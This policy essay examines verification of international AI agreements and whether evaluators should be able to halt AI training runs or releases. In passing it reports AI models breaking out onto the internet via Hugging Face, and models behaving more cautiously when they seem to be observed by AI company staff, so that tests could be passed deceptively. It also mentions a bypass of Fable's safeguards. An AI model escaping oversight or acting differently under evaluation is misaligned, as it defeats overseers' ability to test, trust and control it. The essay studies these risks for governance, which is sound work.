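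Keeping track of declared chips should be easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, modelled on the START treaty, and estimates that this could be ready within two years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding checks during construction for hidden rooms that could hold extra chips. The obstacle to all of this is a lack of legal authority. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools and rates compulsory hardware inventories as having low feasibility, because no international body can make developers submit them.

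Counting chips does not show what they are used for, since the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could use a neutron detector to tell a banned missile from an identical-looking permitted one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that AI has no comparable physical test for detecting harm in advance. Proposed treaties therefore tend to limit the number of computing operations in a training run, which inspectors can estimate from the chips used and how long they run.

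### How small a data centre could break the rules?

The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Two others set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷. The table shows how long data centres of different sizes would take to reach each limit, with size measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The times are based on each chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed.

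| Size in H100s | Could outsiders find it if nobody hid it? | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 10,000 | Usually, from its large cooling plant | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Rarely, because its cooling units resemble a hotel's or hospital's | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | No, because it fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 790 years |

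The looser limit suits the available detection methods because a violator would need a data centre so large that satellites, electricity records or construction workers would probably reveal it. Under the strict limit, a violator could break the treaty in a month with about 1,000 chips in an ordinary building. The draft treaty would require monitoring for clusters of more than 16 H100s, but satellites cannot find clusters that small.

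Deliberate concealment makes this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. Their threshold for easy detection, about 10,000 H100s, depends on one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, they also need fewer operations to reach the same dangerous ability, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit towards sizes that nobody can detect.

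Research needs even fewer chips than training. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models of 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight H100s provide. A few researchers could do such work in an ordinary office. They would still need a large cluster to learn which ideas work at full scale, and some of the most important ideas help much more at that scale. A secret team could therefore prepare for a breakthrough unnoticed but would risk exposure when it tried to use the results.

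Detecting a banned model after it has been trained is almost useless because the model may already have been copied. UNSCOM could demolish Iraq's Al Hakam plant and know that it was gone, but inspectors who found a banned model could never be sure they had deleted every copy. Daley argues that monitoring must therefore work during training, with a rapid procedure for challenging a suspicious run.

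### Would inspectors be spies?

Read-only access prevents inspectors from changing a file but not from remembering or copying it. An inspector from either country who understood the training methods of the other's labs could take that knowledge home. The conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe between transparency and security would be unusually severe, because the same data centre may serve commercial customers, researchers and the military. Daley adds that even a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a lab runs experiments or how quickly a country can mobilise its chips.

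AI Frontiers replies that rival states can steal most of these secrets already. Employees change jobs, publish research and describe breakthroughs on company Slack, and foreign agents can bribe or threaten them. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* gives this view some support by describing how exposed American facilities are. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department drafted restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centres, but the administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing.

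The reply is still unconvincing. Theft is risky and usually yields fragments, while inspectors would get lawful access to nearly everything. The exchange would also be unequal for as long as American labs had more to lose. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China favours AI arms control partly because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. Inspections could also make sabotage easier, because someone who had worked inside would have a better idea of what to attack. The report that TIME describes found that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more.

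Governments could reduce the exposure by letting inspectors see less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests trial inspections of only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring. Scher proposes AI reviewers that read all of a lab's code but report only possible violations to human inspectors. Both sides would have to trust the reviewers, and a clever engineer might deceive them.

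### What about hidden chips and sudden expulsion?

AI Frontiers proposes looking for secret projects by auditing chip makers' production and sales, comparing the totals with declared computing power, and then checking satellite images and electricity use. Dodge and Hochberg think this is hopeless. In a passage they say an AI model largely wrote, they argue that computing time, trained models and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. They also cite smuggling cases, including one in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

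Smuggling is a serious problem for chip accounting, but their conclusion goes too far. The policy they prefer, strict export controls on the same chips, also depends on knowing where chips go. Governments that tracked new chips from the factory would mainly have to worry about the ones already in circulation. Effective training across thousands of ordinary consumer devices would be more damaging, because Baker and colleagues say it would undermine checks designed for specialised AI chips.

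Expelling inspectors could do more damage in AI than it did in North Korea, which tested its first bomb nearly four years after ordering them out. An AI company would still have its chips, staff and code, so it could start a banned training run the same day. But the run might take weeks or months, and the other government would at least know from the expulsion that something was wrong.

AI Frontiers proposes deterrence, in which either country could respond with export controls, sabotage of important suppliers or cyberattacks that corrupt the other's training runs. These threats might discourage a government from expelling inspectors, but they also give it a reason not to admit inspectors, who would learn where such an attack would do the most harm. The threat of export controls may also weaken. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of essential chip technology will last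 another five to ten years.

A government that expelled inspectors would also lose its own view of the other country's labs. That matters only to a government that wants the slowdown to continue. Dodge and Hochberg are sure that China would not want this and would cheat from the start. AI Frontiers expects both countries to fear mass unemployment, terrorism and uncontrolled AI enough to cooperate. Daley thinks mutual warning could appeal to both sides if neither expects a small lead to last, but a country that expected its lead to become decisive would have little reason to reveal what it was doing.

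The two governments could test inspection methods before settling that question. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing ideas later used in the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Daley wants AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists to run much shorter trials, perhaps unofficially at first, to find out what each method can detect, how quickly it gives warning and which secrets it reveals.

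## Should AI inspectors be able to stop a training run or a release?

Trials of the kind Daley wants would show how quickly inspectors can detect a dangerous training run, but not who should be able to stop it. That question became urgent in the United States in June 2026. On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would let the government block dangerous AI models. Two days later, with no such law in place, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline.

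The main proposals since then would let the government block a model but give evaluators no power to halt one. There is a reasonable case for letting evaluators impose a short hold, but a much weaker one for letting them impose a hold with no time limit, because nobody yet has reliable tests for some of the worst dangers.

### Why advice may not be enough

Amodei's argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential* rests mainly on the speed of AI progress. Congress can take several years to act, while in four years AI models went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at leading AI companies. He thought official action in mid-2026 was already at least a year behind. METR later estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which strengthens his argument.

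Dangerous behaviour can also develop faster than a committee can meet. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). An evaluator who had to write a report and wait for a reply would probably have been too late.

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall a model after the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or thieves copy them. A power to stop only releases would not help if a model were stolen before release, when it may have no safeguards.

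Competition gives companies a reason to discount advice, because a developer that delays a model alone may lose customers to a rival that does not. A legal halt can apply the same standard to both. Companies sometimes slow down voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after a series of incidents, but an evaluator's warning about something that has not happened yet is easier to dismiss than an incident that has. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts a role for private evaluators but says they can never replace a government's authority to act.

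### Amodei's proposal

Amodei previously supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices. He worried that detailed rules written too early would impose useless work and miss the real dangers. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released earlier in 2026, showed how well AI could find weaknesses in computer systems. He now compares frontier models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground.

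Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed version, a legislative framework, with the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Outside evaluators would assess four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The evaluators would see the company's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it.

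A government agency could then act if it found one of four violations:

- **Missing work:** the company has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- **Wrong evaluator:** the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- **Poor access:** the evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- **Serious danger:** the company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

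The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic also suggests requiring the agency to ask a court for each remedy, or letting it impose emergency measures that lapse unless a court upholds them. The agency could not act merely because its officials thought a model was dangerous.

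Treating poor access for evaluators as a violation is the best idea in Anthropic's framework. A state under IAEA safeguards can face less risk from obstructing inspectors than from committing an obvious breach. Under Anthropic's rule, a company that kept evaluators from the evidence could lose the right to release its next model.

The framework is weaker on training because its remedies apply to deployment and do not include an order to stop a training run. Companies would have to report on risks from models they use internally, but a model could be stolen or misbehave before the agency had finished reading the report. Amodei accepts that governments may need stronger measures if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he does not want to write those rules yet.

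Anthropic's limits on the agency would also give companies good reason to look for a lenient evaluator, because the agency could act on a serious danger only if the company or its evaluator reported it. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

### Rival plans and their critics

OpenAI had published a different plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), eight days earlier. Under that plan, the most capable models would need an evaluation from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block anything. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

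Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. An understaffed agency would let models through by default, because developers could release them if the evaluator missed the deadline.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. A July bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The government could order a shutdown only in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a power to block the release of unsafe models but had not settled its scope (Stan, *Senate AI bill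 would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | What the order could cover | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | Nobody | Nothing | A late evaluation does not delay release |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, perhaps only through a court | New releases, and existing models in extreme cases | Four listed violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | A running AI system | Certain emergencies |
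| Senate draft | The government | The release of certain advanced models | The company can go to federal court |

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Khan similarly compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a start-up would meet just as it reached the frontier. The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not explain why OpenAI opposes a power to block when it would benefit from the same barrier.

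Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the kill switch bill on different grounds, arguing that a built-in switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. CyberScoop warns that such switches will not be a simple fix. A switch would attract attackers, and hospitals or power companies that relied on a model could suffer if someone turned it off. These risks are a good reason to secure the switch and plan for its use, but not to leave a developer unable to shut down its own system.

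### Would companies show less to someone who can stop them?

A company that knew an evaluator could stop an expensive training run would have reason to invite fewer evaluators, give them narrower tasks and bring lawyers to the meetings. Engineers might stop mentioning half-formed worries to evaluators. Such informal conversations matter because auditors mainly need access to people, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents can be as useless as none.

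A law could require companies to admit evaluators, but it could not make staff speak freely. After the Commerce Department's June order took Anthropic's models offline, the company promised the government more access to future models before release, according to UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. Anthropic was trying to get its products back on the market, so this shows only that a power to stop a model can be used to bargain for formal access.

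### Stopping the wrong model

Evaluators could also halt safe work because they lack agreed ways to measure its risks. Khan notes that no agreed method exists for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Those are two of the four risks in Anthropic's framework. Even cyber and biological risks lack agreed methods.

The model may not behave normally during the test either. In August 2026, Transluce reported that models changed their behaviour depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to AI company employees. Krywko reports that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

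This uncertainty can mislead an evaluator in either direction. A dangerous model could pass a test by behaving cautiously during it, and a harmless model could fail because the test was badly designed. The same uncertainty also weakens the company's own claim that a model is safe. An evaluator's stop should therefore be short and easy to reverse, so that a second team can check the finding before anyone treats it as settled.

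Responsibility could also shift from developers to evaluators. OpenAI wants developers to remain responsible for release decisions, and there is a real danger that a company would treat an evaluator's approval as proof of safety. The FAA, which Amodei uses as a model for AI oversight, certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the safety review to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes then killed 346 people. Anthropic's answer is that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. It would also help if evaluators could object to a model without having to certify any model as safe.

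### What happened when the government did stop a model

The June order is the best evidence that officials could misuse a power to stop AI work. Anthropic received the order on a Friday evening, in a letter that barred all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company could not reliably tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it removed access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so,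 but the government had given it no written evidence to answer.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreign nationals from every country. It also questions whether answering a user's prompt counts as exporting a model, because the user never sees the weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

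The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none had needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos again, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, and general access returned the next day. Business customers in Europe and Asia had gone 19 days without the models and had no way to appeal.

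Opponents of a power to block can fairly cite all this, but the government did it without the kind of statute they oppose. Rejecting a new law would leave officials with the old one, which sets no published safety standard and requires no independent finding. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) gives a similar summary of Rozenshtein's argument, that Washington has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent rules for using it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration had still not published its newer system for reviewing models in October. On the day it lost its models, Anthropic repeated its support for a power to block, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process.

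Political pressure can also keep a dangerous model on the market, and so can friendships between auditors and the staff they inspect. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to go drinking with the staff on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An evaluator in that position might never use a power to halt, and outsiders could wrongly conclude that nothing was wrong.

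### A worked example: 36 days to stop a 30-day run

The timing condition from the nuclear cases also applies to AI. People have to notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the harm is done. Suppose a company will finish training a dangerous model in 30 days (all figures in this example are invented). Noticing the problem takes 10 days, confirming it takes 6, the company's own review takes 5, an outside body needs 14 to receive the case and decide, and stopping the run takes 1. These steps take 36 days in total, so training would finish six days before the run could be stopped.

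The table changes one step at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Step | Starting figure | Faster version | New total | Slower version | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 10 days | 4 days | 30 days | 90 days | 116 days |
| Confirm it | 6 days | 2 days | 32 days | 21 days | 51 days |
| Company review | 5 days | 1 day | 32 days | 14 days | 45 days |
| Escalation and outside decision | 14 days | 1 day | **23 days** | 60 days | 82 days |
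| Stop the run | 1 day | Same day | 35 days | 7 days | 42 days |

Only a faster outside decision stops the run in time. Faster noticing cuts the total to 30 days, but the model is already finished by then. Slow noticing is still the most harmful delay. If noticing takes 90 days, the response comes two months too late even if every other step is instant.

A delay that long is realistic. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was effectively a shared message board. The company discovered this only after its models had broken into Hugging Face.

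If evaluators could halt the run themselves, they would skip the company's review and the outside decision, cutting the total from 36 days to 17. Let *D* be the number of days needed to notice and confirm the problem. The ordinary route takes *D* + 20 days and the evaluators' route takes *D* + 1, so their power to halt the run changes the result only when *D* is at least 10 and less than 29. The ordinary route is already fast enough when *D* is below 10, and neither route is when *D* is 29 or more.

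A power to halt is therefore most useful to evaluators who can watch the work as it happens. An evaluator who visits for three weeks and then leaves would seldom have a chance to use it. At first, continuous access would do more good than a power to halt, and a company can grant it without a change in the law.

Letting evaluators pause the run before they have confirmed the problem would cut the total to 11 days but cause more false alarms. Even 11 days would be too slow if the harm took four days, as it might when a company already uses a model internally. The company would then need automatic monitors that suspend an AI agent within minutes, and the evaluators would check that the monitors work.

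### Five ways to limit the power

Several designs fall between advice that a company can ignore and an evaluator who can stop work indefinitely.

| Design | Who decides | How a company could evade it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary hold pending review | Evaluator starts it; an agency or court extends or ends it | Move the work to another training run, or stall until the hold lapses | A few days' delay |
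| Stop that lasts unless an official lifts it | Evaluator starts it; the official can end it | Put political pressure on the official | Delay until the official acts, possibly weeks |
| Triggers fixed in advance | Whoever writes the rule | Train the model to pass the test, or stay just below the limit | A needless stop, repeated until someone changes the rule |
| Direct report to government | An official | Keep evidence from the evaluator | An investigation and exposed secrets, or worse if officials overreact |
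| Publication if a company ignores a finding | Evaluator | Redact the details or make a token change | Damage to the company's reputation |

A temporary hold suits training best. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can resume a paused run later and use the chips for other work in the meantime. A five-day hold would lengthen a 30-day run by a sixth, but five false alarms would nearly double it, so evaluators would need a limit on how many holds they could impose. A company could then wait to break the rules until the evaluators had used all their holds. Von Stengel found the same weakness in inspection games. Returning a hold to the evaluator whenever a reviewer upheld it would reduce the problem.

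The hold would also have to cover the dangerous activity, whatever the company called it. Otherwise an engineer could copy the model and keep training the copy under another name. Evaluators should place a hold on a release before launch if they can, because withdrawing a model that customers already rely on does much more harm than delaying it for a few days.

If a stop lasts until an official lifts it, a slow agency cannot let a dangerous model through by default, as it could under OpenAI's deadline. Snapback worked on the same principle, because inaction brought the sanctions back. But officials may hesitate to lift even a mistaken stop, because they could be blamed if the model later caused a disaster, while a delay would hurt the company and its customers. A deadline for a written decision, with a quick appeal to a court, would limit such delays.

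Fixed triggers work best for facts that are easy to check. Anyone can check whether a company published its evaluation, and the evaluator can document being refused access. Fixed triggers work much less well for measurements of danger. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was so uncertain that a trigger set at a doubling might or might not have stopped the company, depending on how someone analysed the same data.

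A direct report to government gets an evaluator's evidence to an official who can compel a company to act, but it works badly if that official has no agreed procedure. The June order shows how an official might overreact to a single weakness. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors underreacted and were still preparing a mild penalty when the bank failed. A report to government therefore needs a deadline for the response and a standard for judging the evidence.

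Publication is the easiest of the five to use. It could put pressure on a company that needs investors, and Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But public pressure takes time to build, and it may fade if a rival releases something similar. An evaluator might also have to leave out the details that make a finding alarming, because attackers could use them. Without those details, the company could respond with only a vague promise.

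The most promising combination would let the evaluator impose a hold of about five days, after which an agency would decide whether to extend it and have to justify any extension in court. Missing evaluations and refused access would block a release automatically. The evaluator could act quickly without making the final decision, and the agency could not do nothing. A government could still abuse its part of the power, but a judge would see the evidence within days.

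Companies could try the first part without waiting for Congress. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, so OpenAI could promise to delay a launch for five days whenever an embedded assessor asked the committee to meet. Anthropic could give METR a similar right and name the people who would hear its objections. One or two real disputes would show whether evaluators raise too many alarms and whether staff become less willing to talk to them.
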